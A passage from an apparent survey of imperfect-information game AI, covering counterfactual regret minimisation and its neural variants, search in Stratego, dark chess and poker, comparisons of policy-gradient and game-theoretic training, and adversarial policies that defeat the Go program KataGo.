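In a two-player zero-sum game this is enough to reach equilibrium. Let $\bar u$ be player 1's average payoff during training, and let $\bar\pi_1$ and $\bar\pi_2$ be the average policies. In these averages, each iteration's policy counts in proportion to the player's own probability of reaching the information set. The two average regrets are

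$$R_1=\max_{\pi_1}u_1(\pi_1,\bar\pi_2)-\bar u,\qquad R_2=\bar u-\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\bar\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

When we add the two players' average regrets, the average payoff $\bar u$ cancels, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The sum is twice the exploitability of the average policies, so exploitability is the mean of the two average regrets and goes to zero as they do. In general-sum games the payoffs do not cancel, so this argument fails.

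Regret matching is not a safe way to play against an opponent. Neller and Lanctot (2013) point out in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that an opponent who ran the same calculation could predict each new policy and exploit it before the learner could adjust. The program therefore trains in private and plays the average of its training policies.

Zinkevich and colleagues applied CFR to two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about $3.2\times10^{14}$ information sets. They reduced the game to 57 million information sets by sorting similar cards into ten groups per betting round. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, a worst-case opponent inside the simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with 750 thousandths against a player who always folds. An opponent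 could win more in the full game by using distinctions that the simplified one ignores. A later variant, CFR+, resets negative regrets to zero. The program Cepheus was trained with CFR+ on the full game for 68 days on 4,800 processors.

Storing an average policy takes a second table, and when a program solves a position during play, using its current policy would be preferable. In *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, Li and Huang (2026) note that the current policy, or last iterate, of CFR+'s learning rule fails to converge even on a game with three actions per player. They prove that the last iterate of a modified rule converges to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. The modified rule adds a forecast of the coming payoffs without changing the length of the vector of accumulated regrets. The inverse of that length acts as the step size,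 so the step size levels off as the length does during learning.

This rule evaluates the payoffs twice per round. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026), Li and Huang analyse a version that needs only one evaluation. They tried it on 240 random games, and it met their condition for fast convergence in all 163 that had a unique mixed equilibrium. Neither proof extends from one-shot games to sequential games such as poker.

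### Networks in place of tables

Sorting cards into groups takes expert knowledge. It also requires some idea of the solution, because whether two hands are similar depends on how good players use them. In *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018) replaced the tables with neural networks that work on the full game. In each iteration, their method, Deep CFR, explores part of the game by trying every action of one player and sampling a single action for the opponent and for chance. It stores the regrets it finds and trains a network from scratch to predict the average regret in any information set. Regret matching again turns these predictions into a policy. A second network is trained to approximate the average policy.

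Brown and colleagues tested Deep CFR on flop hold'em, a shortened poker game with more than a billion information sets, using a network with 98,948 parameters. Deep CFR beat Neural Fictitious Self-Play and was competitive with programs that used hand-made card groups.

Predicting regrets with a network weakens the guarantee. Average regret is guaranteed only to fall below a constant, which is proportional to the square root of the network's prediction error. This constant also grows with the number of information sets, so the bound is loose for the large games that need a network. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) removes one source of error, the second network that Deep CFR uses to approximate the average policy. The method keeps the regret network from every iteration, picks one at random before each game and follows it to the end. This reproduces the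 average policy, and it was less exploitable than Deep CFR in poker.

Deep CFR also relies on a perfect simulator, because it must return to the same decision to try each action. A learner that can only play the game from start to finish sees the result of just one action at each decision. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) notes that Deep CFR can work with data from such play but performs better with the simulator.

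Learning from single sampled games is difficult because the estimates have high variance. To keep its estimates correct on average, the learner divides each result by its own probability of having reached the decision, a correction known as importance sampling. If it chooses uniformly among five actions at each of ten decisions, it reaches any particular eleventh decision on average once in $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, games. The estimate there is zero in almost every game and 9.8 million times the result in the rare others, which makes it a poor target for training a network.

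Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020) reduced this variance in *DREAM*. A further network predicts the value of each action from everything that both players know, and the correction applies only to the difference between the prediction and what happened. DREAM was the best method without a simulator in Leduc poker and flop hold'em. McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022) show in *ESCHER* that its targets still vary too much in long games. Their method, ESCHER, drops importance sampling altogether and makes two changes:

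- It uses the predicted values themselves to compute regret, without correcting them with the result of the game.
- The player whose policy is being updated samples its actions from a policy that never changes, such as the uniform one. The probability of reaching an information set is then the same in every iteration, and it multiplies all the regrets there by the same constant. Regret matching ignores such constants, since regrets of 1 and 3 give the same probabilities as regrets of 100 and 300.

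ESCHER beat both DREAM and Neural Fictitious Self-Play in more than 90% of games of dark chess, in which players see only part of the board. But it depends more on the value network, because the actual results no longer correct the network's mistakes.

### Solving only the rest of the game

A chess program can analyse the current position without considering how the game got there, but a poker program that does the same can become exploitable. Kubicek and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of matching pennies. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails, and player 1 tries to match the choice. Player 1 wins 1 for matching heads, 2 for matching tails and nothing for a mismatch. At equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 2/3, and player 1 wins 2/3 on average.

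Suppose a program solves only player 1's decision, with the correct belief that player 2 chose heads with probability 2/3. Heads and tails then each earn player 1 an average of 2/3, so every policy is optimal in this smaller problem, and the solver may return "always heads". Player 2 can then switch to tails and lose nothing. The smaller problem treats player 2's strategy as fixed, but player 2 can change it in response to the solution.

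The standard fix starts from a blueprint, a policy for the whole game that the program computed in advance. Before the smaller problem begins, the solver lets the opponent choose, in each situation it could be in, whether to continue or to stop and take what it could have earned there against the blueprint. The solver must then find a policy for player 1 that doesn't let the opponent earn more than that in any of these situations, so the result is never more exploitable than the blueprint.

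A safe solver does not always improve on the blueprint. If the blueprint in this example shows heads half of the time, player 1 wins 1/2 on average when player 2 chooses heads and 1 when player 2 chooses tails. Changing this probability in either direction would give player 2 a better result in one of the two cases, so the solver returns the blueprint unchanged.

Poker programs solve the rest of the hand for all the cards that either player might hold. They describe the current situation with a public belief state, which consists of everything both players can see and a probability for each set of private cards a player might hold. In the small poker game, player 2's belief that player 1 holds an ace starts at 1/2 and rises to 3/4 after a bet, if player 1 follows the equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, a public belief state has a single value, as a chess position does. A program can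 therefore look a few moves ahead and use a network to estimate the value of the remaining play, as long as the network's input includes the beliefs.

DeepStack (2017) played two-player no-limit hold'em by recomputing its policy at each decision, using networks that estimated a value for every possible hand. Libratus (2017) computed a blueprint on a simplified game, solved the later betting rounds in detail during play, and beat top professionals. ReBeL (2020) learned its value network by self-play over public belief states, much as AlphaZero learns over board positions. To make it harder to exploit, it plays the policy from a random iteration of its solver, so the opponent cannot know which policy it is facing. Student of Games (2023) applied one algorithm to chess, Go and poker. It alternates between solving a small tree of future moves with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) and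 adding moves to the tree.

### The cost of listing what is hidden

A Texas hold'em player has 1,326 possible hands, so a public belief state for two players contains 2,652 probabilities. In Stratego, each player can arrange the pieces in more than $10^{33}$ ways, too many for any program to store a probability for each.

In Fog of War chess, also called dark chess, players see only the squares to which their pieces can move, and they win by capturing the king. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) calculate that a player must often consider a million positions, and sometimes a billion. The earlier poker methods require the common-knowledge set, which is larger still. It also includes positions that a player knows to be impossible, if the opponent might not know that the player knows this, and so on. This set can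 have $10^{18}$ members in Fog of War chess, compared with at most 1.6 million in two-player hold'em.

Obscuro lists all positions consistent with its own observations and samples a few hundred of them, instead of computing that set. It builds a small game around the sample, discarding any position if it can work out that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. It then alternates between solving this game with a variant of CFR and expanding the most relevant lines until its time runs out. The chess engine Stockfish supplies the values at the ends of the lines. Obscuro plays from the solver's last iterate, although the proofs cover only the average of the iterates.

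Discarding positions can remove something that matters, so the method has no general guarantee. The evidence for it comes from matches:

| Opponent | Games | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier best program | 1,000 | 85.1% |
| Human players rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97% |
| Top-ranked human player | 20 | 80% |

Obscuro ran on ordinary consumer hardware. Zhang and Sandholm also tested it against versions with parts removed. Obscuro normally mixes between at most three moves, and only when its solution looks safe. Of the removals, allowing unlimited mixing hurt most, and the full version scored 70.2% against that version. An equilibrium may require more mixing, but the small probabilities that the solver gives to poor moves are partly errors. With a crude evaluation function in place of Stockfish's, the program scored only 18% against the full version but still scored 55% against the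 earlier program. Obscuro depends on two things that many games lack: a list of possible positions that fits in memory, and a strong evaluation function, which ordinary chess supplies.

### Ataraxos

Stratego has neither of these advantages, and DeepNash played it without search. Ataraxos, a Stratego program by Sokota and colleagues, searches by sampling possible arrangements of the hidden pieces instead of listing them.

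Ataraxos trains one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them, using policy gradient self-play with a pull towards a reference policy. A weaker pull requires smaller updates, so training starts with a strong pull and large updates and reduces both over time. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the pull too quickly produced early gains but made the play too predictable, which often left the program easy to exploit and slowed later learning. Weakening it too slowly kept the program weak.

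After self-play ends, a belief network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces one by one from what a player has seen. During a game, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from this network, tries each candidate move in them, and plays both sides forward for 40 moves. It values each move by averaging the predicted results. It then takes one more step of magnetic mirror descent, the kind of update it used in training, for the current decision only.

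The belief network assumes that the opponent plays as Ataraxos would, and this kind of assumption makes search unsafe. The update limits the damage by pulling towards both the network's policy and the reference. The table gives Elo ratings, where a player rated 100 points higher than its opponent has an expected score of about 64%.

| Search during play | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 2095 |
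| 200 playouts, 10 moves deep | 0.26 | 2169 |
| 1,000 playouts, 40 moves deep (the version used in matches) | 1.26 | 2218 |
| The same, with beliefs from random play | 1.07 | 2148 |
| The same, without the pull towards the reference | 1.26 | 2174 |
| The same, without the pull towards the network's policy | 1.26 | 1733 |

Without the pull towards the network's own policy, search made the program 362 points worse than it was with no search. According to Sokota and colleagues, search without this pull adapts too closely to quirks of the simulated opponent that real opponents do not share.

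Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated Stratego player. Niemeijer was paid for each win and draw, and he knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. These results are stronger evidence of skill than DeepNash's 42 wins in 50 online games, because most strong players had left that platform by then and DeepNash's opponents did not know they faced a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. The two programs have never played each other because DeepNash's code no longer runs.

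Training Ataraxos took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, plus four days on four chips for the belief network, and cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. Ataraxos also needed about 160 million games of self-play, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash, so faster software explains only part of the saving.

The same method worked in three other games. In Barrage Stratego, a variant with 8 pieces per player instead of 40, Ataraxos won four 50-game matches against three of the four top-ranked players. It played the first three matches using its policy network without search. Niemeijer, ranked first, lost the closest of these by 21 wins to 26, then lost to the version with search by 14 to 31.

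Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and try to score 25 points together. Ataraxos set new records for every number of players, with average scores from 24.41 with five players to 24.86 with three. The average rose with each additional player who used search. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, Ataraxos beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by 0.199 points per deal, or by 0.152 without search. The convergence theory behind the regularised updates covers only two-player zero-sum games, so the evidence that the method works in Hanabi and *dou dizhu* comes from these results.

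### Reinforcement learning during play

Making only a single update limits how much search can worsen play, but also how much it can improve it. Kubicek and colleagues instead continue the policy gradient training during play, on the rest of the game. They run the safe method without building the smaller game explicitly. A small temporary network learns the opponent's added choice between stopping and continuing, and a transformer generates sequences of moves that lead to possible current situations. The program restores its original weights after each game because changes that help in one position worsen play in others.

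They also study a simpler variant that fixes its beliefs about earlier play and relies on a constant pull towards the blueprint. If the blueprint has exploitability $\epsilon$, the pull has strength $\eta$ and the largest payoff is $M$, re-solving an entire game this way leaves exploitability of at most

$$\epsilon+M\sqrt{4\epsilon/\eta}$$

With $M=1$ and $\eta=0.2$, the bound on exploitability is 0.045 for a blueprint with exploitability 0.0001, but 0.65 for one with exploitability 0.02, which is too loose to guarantee much. When search covers only part of the game, exploitability can exceed the bound. Keeping the reference constant still matters in practice. In rock-paper-scissors and biased matching pennies, a reference that moved with the policy let play drift towards a best response to the blueprint, and that best response is easy to exploit.

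In small games, where Kubicek and colleagues could measure exploitability exactly, training during play greatly improved poor blueprints. The safe method did best with these, but it made play slightly worse with the strongest blueprints for Leduc poker and a small version of Goofspiel, probably because of sampling noise and too little training time. In large games, they compared each method with a blueprint that received the same extra computing time for ordinary training. Every method that trained for many steps beat the single-update search that Ataraxos uses. In Battleship, the single-update search brought only marginal gains, while the best method had a win rate above 80% against the blueprint. The variant with fixed beliefs often beat the safe one, but these matches do not measure how either would fare against an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

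## Do game-theoretic algorithms outperform ordinary policy gradients?

Fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) provably reach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Ordinary policy gradients have no such guarantee, and in matching pennies they spiral away from the equilibrium. Over the past decade, most researchers working on games with hidden information therefore built neural versions of these three algorithms. Their papers included policy gradients such as PPO mainly as baselines, which the new methods beat.

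The opposing view is that the proofs guarantee much less once neural networks and sampled games replace tables. Finding a best response requires a compute-intensive training run, regret targets become noisy, and the average policy that the proofs cover becomes hard to extract. ESCHER avoids most of the noise, but its fixed exploration policy may seldom reach the situations that matter.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, restated this view as a testable claim, the policy gradient hypothesis. It holds that well-tuned policy gradients resembling magnetic mirror descent do at least as well as deep learning methods derived from the three provable algorithms. It covers two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, and only model-free methods, which learn from played games without search. They reason that PPO already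 contains the main parts of magnetic mirror descent. Its entropy bonus, a reward for randomness, acts like a pull towards uniform play, and its clipping rule limits the size of each step.

Rudolph and colleagues suspect that PPO had done badly, despite the similarity between the two methods, because it was poorly tuned. Researchers who expected PPO to fail had little reason to tune it carefully, and many judged algorithms only by matches between them, which are hard to interpret when strategies beat one another in a cycle. The usual settings also don't suit these games. In Rudolph's team's experiments, the entropy bonus worked best with a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, while the PPO defaults in seven popular software libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. PPO with default settings is therefore close to the unregularised self-play that cycles.

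### Seven algorithms on five games

Most earlier papers reported exact exploitability only for tiny games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. An algorithm can do well in such games by visiting the same few situations repeatedly, but in a large game it must play sensibly in situations it has never encountered. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes for games with 6 to 27 million information sets.

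Four of the five games take place on a 3×3 board where neither player sees the other's moves. Phantom tic-tac-toe otherwise follows the usual rules. In dark hex, one player tries to connect the top edge to the bottom and the other the left edge to the right. In both games, a player who picks an occupied cell chooses again, or loses the turn in the "abrupt" version. In the fifth game, Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns raising a claim about all four dice until one of them challenges it.

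The table also gives results for two table-based solvers after 512 iterations on the board games. Discounted CFR is a CFR variant that gives old regrets less weight.

| Game | Information sets (millions) | First player's payoff at equilibrium | Exploitability, discounted CFR | Exploitability, fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 | 0.667 | 0.0004 | 0.102 |
| Dark hex | 6.1 | 1.000 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
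| Liar's Dice | 15.7 | 0.018 | not reported | not reported |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 | 0.550 | 0.0004 | 0.287 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 27.3 | 0.384 | 0.0010 | 0.193 |

The main experiment compared seven deep learning algorithms. Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP), PSRO and ESCHER represented fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, respectively. The generic policy gradients were PPO, magnetic mirror descent and PPG, a variant of PPO that trains its value estimates in a separate phase. The seventh algorithm was R-NaD. Each algorithm was tested with 50 random hyperparameter settings, and each setting ran three times on every game for 10 million steps per run. The five best settings for each algorithm and game then ran again with ten new random seeds, so that a lucky first run could not decide the ranking. The experiment took 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 CPU hours.

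ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO did poorly in most. With the median setting, PSRO's exploitability on the four board games was 0.99 or 1, where 1 is the worst possible, and training each best response for 20 times as long did not help. PSRO found equilibria of dark hex on some seeds. Dark hex is the only one of the five games in which the first player has a strategy that wins whatever the second player does, so a single good response completes the equilibrium. NFSP and R-NaD matched the generic policy gradients in a few cases but usually fell behind. PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent did best and were about equal. Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

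Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have established the hypothesis. Four of their games are much alike. They tested the original NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist, and used a recent neural version only for CFR. They tuned settings only within a factor of eight of the defaults, and some algorithms may need a wider range. Some may also need more than 10 million steps, since all of them were still improving at that point in preliminary runs. Bias is possible too, because the researchers tuned the rivals they expected to lose, and one of the researchers, Samuel Sokota, had introduced magnetic mirror descent. They published every run so that readers could check for it.

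The table also shows that CFR is far better when a program can store and visit the whole game. The magnetic mirror descent runs that the team used to check its code ended with an approximate exploitability of 0.14 on phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 on abrupt dark hex, more than a hundred times the figures for discounted CFR. The hypothesis is about games too large to store and visit in full, and it leaves out poker programs that combine CFR with search.

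### Generals.io without an opponent pool

Even a game with 27 million information sets is small compared with a real-time strategy game. OpenAI Five, which defeated the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, learned by PPO without human demonstrations. But it played some of its training games against past versions of itself, and its designers added hand-made rewards for progress during the game. AlphaStar trained against a league of opponents. Neither result shows whether the past opponents were necessary.

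Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used no game-theoretic algorithms in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. In Generals.io, each of two players expands from a single base across a grid of up to 23×23 cells, sees only their own cells and the neighbouring ones, and wins by capturing the other's base. They trained the agent using PPO with an entropy bonus, playing only against its current self, with no human games and no reward except the final win or loss. Training took seven days on four Nvidia H200 GPUs and covered about 40 billion game turns.

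The agent then played on the public ladder for two months and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Its records against the two highest-rated humans, including a few later games, were 189–67 and 32–18.

An earlier agent for the same game needed imitation of human games, rewards for gaining land and army, and a pool of three past versions as opponents. Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, attributes this to a shortage of experience. The old simulator produced about 3,500 steps per second, and at that speed plain self-play settled on all-out attack, which careful defenders could beat. The new simulator exceeds 40 million turns per second on one GPU. The new agent beat the old one 22–1, and its one loss was due to a failed connection. The network also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the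 effect of more games, but it suggests that some of the added techniques in earlier systems made up for too few games.

Straka and colleagues tested several parts of the recipe separately:

- **Averaged parameters.** On the ladder the agent used a moving average of its network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations. From iteration 4,000 on, the average beat the latest network at every checkpoint of three long runs. Its lead was 65 Elo points on average and 32 at the end.
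- **Filtered moves.** The learner trained only on the quarter of moves whose outcome differed most from expectation. After 24 hours, runs that dropped a quarter, half or three quarters of the moves were 150 to 250 points ahead of runs that used every move. The filter mostly saved time: after the same number of game turns, the difference was small.
- **Shaped rewards.** Rewards for army and land still helped at small budgets, by 150 points after one day on one GPU and 90 after two. By then, two of the four pairs of runs were level.

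The researchers did not test a pool of past opponents. The result shows that an agent can reach the top of this ladder without one, but a pool might have produced a stronger agent. They also did not measure exploitability, and the stronger record still includes 67 losses to one person. The averaged parameters may also provide some of the benefits of a pool, since the researchers attribute the gain to the average retaining replies to opponents that the latest network no longer meets.

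### Where standard PPO falls short

Tuned PPO still has weaknesses that come from its origin in single-agent problems. PPO changes the probability of an action according to its advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average. The usual estimate, generalised advantage estimation, adds up the surprises in the rest of the game:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

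Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later surprises count.

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) shows that the later surprises can be pure noise. Suppose player 1 chooses heads in matching pennies, and player 2, who cannot see this, picks a side at random. Heads and tails are equally good for player 1, so the true advantage of heads is 0. With $\lambda=1$ and perfect values, the first surprise is 0, but the second is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on player 2's pick, so every estimate is wrong by 1. In a game like chess, this noise fades as good players settle on fixed replies, but it remains wherever the equilibrium requires randomness.

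They fix this with a value network that scores each action and receives the hidden information during training. They replace $V(s_t)$ in each surprise with $Q(s_t,a_t)$, the value of the action the player took, and start the estimate from $Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$. In the example, player 2's pick already has a value of $+1$ or $-1$, so the second surprise becomes 0 and the estimate is exact. With an imperfect network, errors in its scores replace the noise.

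PPO with this change, called VRPO, was more than 15% less exploitable than PPO, PPG, magnetic mirror descent and a PPO variant with a shared value network on Liar's Dice and the two abrupt board games. It needed about 5% more computation. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, it won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands against Slumbot, a program built with CFR. Fan and Farina do not call this a decisive win, but their agent used no search in a game where regret methods have been strongest. All the methods in the exploitability comparison were policy gradients, so the 15% reduction shows only that PPO can be improved.

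Better estimates do not help a learner that never finds the good actions. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) made small card games harder with the grid from the EMAgnet tests, where players must walk to the square for each action, with no spare steps. When each walk took 20 steps, regularised PPO learned nothing useful in four-card Goofspiel, and its exploitability stayed near 6. The same algorithm kept improving when training games started from positions in 1,000 recorded games between scripted players, who walked correctly but chose their actions at random.

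Starting training games from recorded positions can change the equilibrium. If a game begins at player 2's decision, with player 1's hidden choice drawn from the recordings, player 2 learns beliefs that fit the recorded players instead of its actual opponent. In a game that Lanier and colleagues built to expose this problem, training only from recorded positions left exploitability above 0.7, while ordinary self-play brought it close to zero. Starting half the games from the beginning, and telling the network which kind of start it faced, removed most of the bias.

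The Generals.io agent also depended on special starting positions. An untrained agent moves at random and rarely captures a distant base, so the first training games placed the bases 2 to 6 steps apart, and later stages widened the distance to between 17 and 28. These exploration failures are not evidence that the specialised algorithms are better, because NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER must also find good actions by playing, and Lanier and colleagues tested only policy gradients.

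### Better versions of CFR and PSRO

The specialised algorithms may also have room to improve. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system, to look for better versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrote the code for CFR's update rules, or for the part of PSRO that weights the stored policies, and the search selected for low exploitability on four small training games. The resulting variants were compared with human-designed versions on 18 games, including those four. The CFR variant had lower exploitability than all seven of its competitors on 15 games, and the PSRO variant had lower exploitability than all five of its competitors on 12.

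Much of the evolved code fitted only the training games. Li and colleagues cut the CFR variant down to three changes:

- It leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average policy, because early play is poor.
- It shrinks negative regrets to half or less at every iteration, so an action that once looked bad can quickly return.
- It adds a forecast of the next regret before it chooses a policy.

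The short version was typically about six times as exploitable as the full discovered algorithm on the training games, but about a quarter less exploitable on the unseen games. The shortened PSRO variant subtracts the average payoff of the stored policies from each policy's payoff, then applies regret matching. It was about an eighth less exploitable than the original variant on the unseen games.

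These results come from a single search, and the new rules have no convergence proof. The 500-iteration delay is also exactly half of the 1,000 iterations after which the researchers scored each algorithm, so it may work better for runs of that length than for others. Evidently, the tabular versions of CFR and PSRO could still be improved. But all the games had fewer than 350,000 information sets, and the program computed every payoff and best response exactly. The neural versions suffer from sampling noise and need a lot of computation to train each response, and the search did not address either problem.

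### What would decide the matter

The evidence favours regularised policy gradients as the first choice for model-free training in large two-player zero-sum games. A test that could overturn this conclusion would compare the best current version of each family, such as Global PSRO and VRPO, with each tuned by its own advocates. The algorithms should get equal total computing time, because the time per step differs between them, and should run until their exploitability stops falling. The code from Rudolph and colleagues can measure exploitability exactly, but the test needs a wider variety of games, including long games that are hard to explore and games with payoffs as uneven as those of no-limit poker. If a specialised algorithm reliably ended with lower exploitability than the policy gradients across most of these games, this conclusion would be wrong.

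Generals.io is too large for an agent's distance from equilibrium to be measured exactly, but its public simulator and training code allow a controlled comparison of training methods. Researchers could keep the network and computing budget fixed and vary only the training opponent, using the current policy, a pool of past policies or a PSRO mixture. They would then freeze each agent and train new challengers against it, with equal computing budgets. The agent that loses least to its challengers would have the strongest case for being near equilibrium, regardless of its ladder record.

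## Can strong agents be beaten by opponents trained against them?

Strong agents can lose to opponents trained against them, even when those opponents are otherwise weak players. The clearest case comes from Go, where an opponent that amateurs can beat wins almost every game against a superhuman program. An agent's record against the opponents it has met therefore doesn't measure its exploitability, which is how badly it would do against the opponent best able to beat it.

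### Why ratings can mislead

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn a match record into one number per player. They predict that player A beats player B with probability

$$p_{AB}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_B-r_A)/400}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the players' ratings. This works only if strength is transitive, so that a player who beats B also beats everyone B beats. Suppose instead that A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. If all three play each other equally often, each wins half its games. Their ratings are then equal, and the formula predicts 50% for every match.

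The ratings also depend on which other agents are in the pool. If a second copy of C joins and every agent plays every other agent equally often, A loses more of its games and B wins more. The best-fitting ratings put B 72 points above C and A 72 points below C. The formula then predicts that B beats A 70% of the time, but A still wins 90% of their games.

*Deviation Ratings* (2025) traces the problem to measuring a player's strength with a single number. Elo remains popular partly because it can be updated from a few results per player. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that Elo often predicts well even on real data that violate its assumptions, but its ranking of players can depend on who plays whom, even when strength is transitive. An agent can also earn a high rating by exploiting quirks of the opponents in its pool and still be easy to exploit.

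Some researchers argued that such cycles become less common in games like Go as players get stronger, so a very strong program would also be hard to exploit.

### Beating KataGo with bad Go

In Go, two players place stones on a 19×19 grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

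Researchers trained an adversary against a fixed version of KataGo. Like AlphaZero, the adversary combined a neural network with a tree search. But it learned only from its own moves, not KataGo's, because its purpose was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so training began against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

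The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the adversary. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

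They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, this time using 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary also beat the unpatched program. The table shows its results by number of visits, which is roughly the number of positions KataGo's search examines per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
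| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence. The adversary loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo, so the three form a cycle like A, B and C above. The adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo corresponds to an Elo lead of about 600 points, and a rating based on those games alone would put it far above every human.

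### The ring

The adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its estimated win probability typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These figures understate the weakness they share with KataGo, because the adversary's search simulated KataGo's replies instead of theirs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's game records. Without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games, and he won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other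 people have since used ring attacks against several more programs.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversary had lost all 50 test games against a new network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

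Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **Training on ring positions.** They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had more than twice as much of this training as the May 2023 network.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** For nine rounds, they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo.
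- **A different network.** KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge large rings. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

All three programs lost to newly trained adversaries.

| Defence | New attack | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
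| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, adversary from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was new. In it, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from capturing one back. All the other attacks were versions of the ring attack.

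The defences did make attacking harder. The adversary's 65% win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. Defending against an adversary that no longer changes also takes little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, each new KataGo quickly learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. Finding the next attack took 18 times as much computing power in total as defending, which limited how many attacks the program could train against.

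Later work has reduced the weakness but not removed it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional layers with a transformer, which cut the ring adversary's success rate from 70% to 24% on 24 of the published attack games. Those games came from an existing adversary, so the result does not measure how the new network would do against one trained to beat it. KataGo has since adopted transformer networks, as AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* announced. These networks are stronger at ordinary Go, but the vision transformer's 78% loss rate is a reason not to assume they are safe from ring attacks.

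### Positions that self-play does not reach

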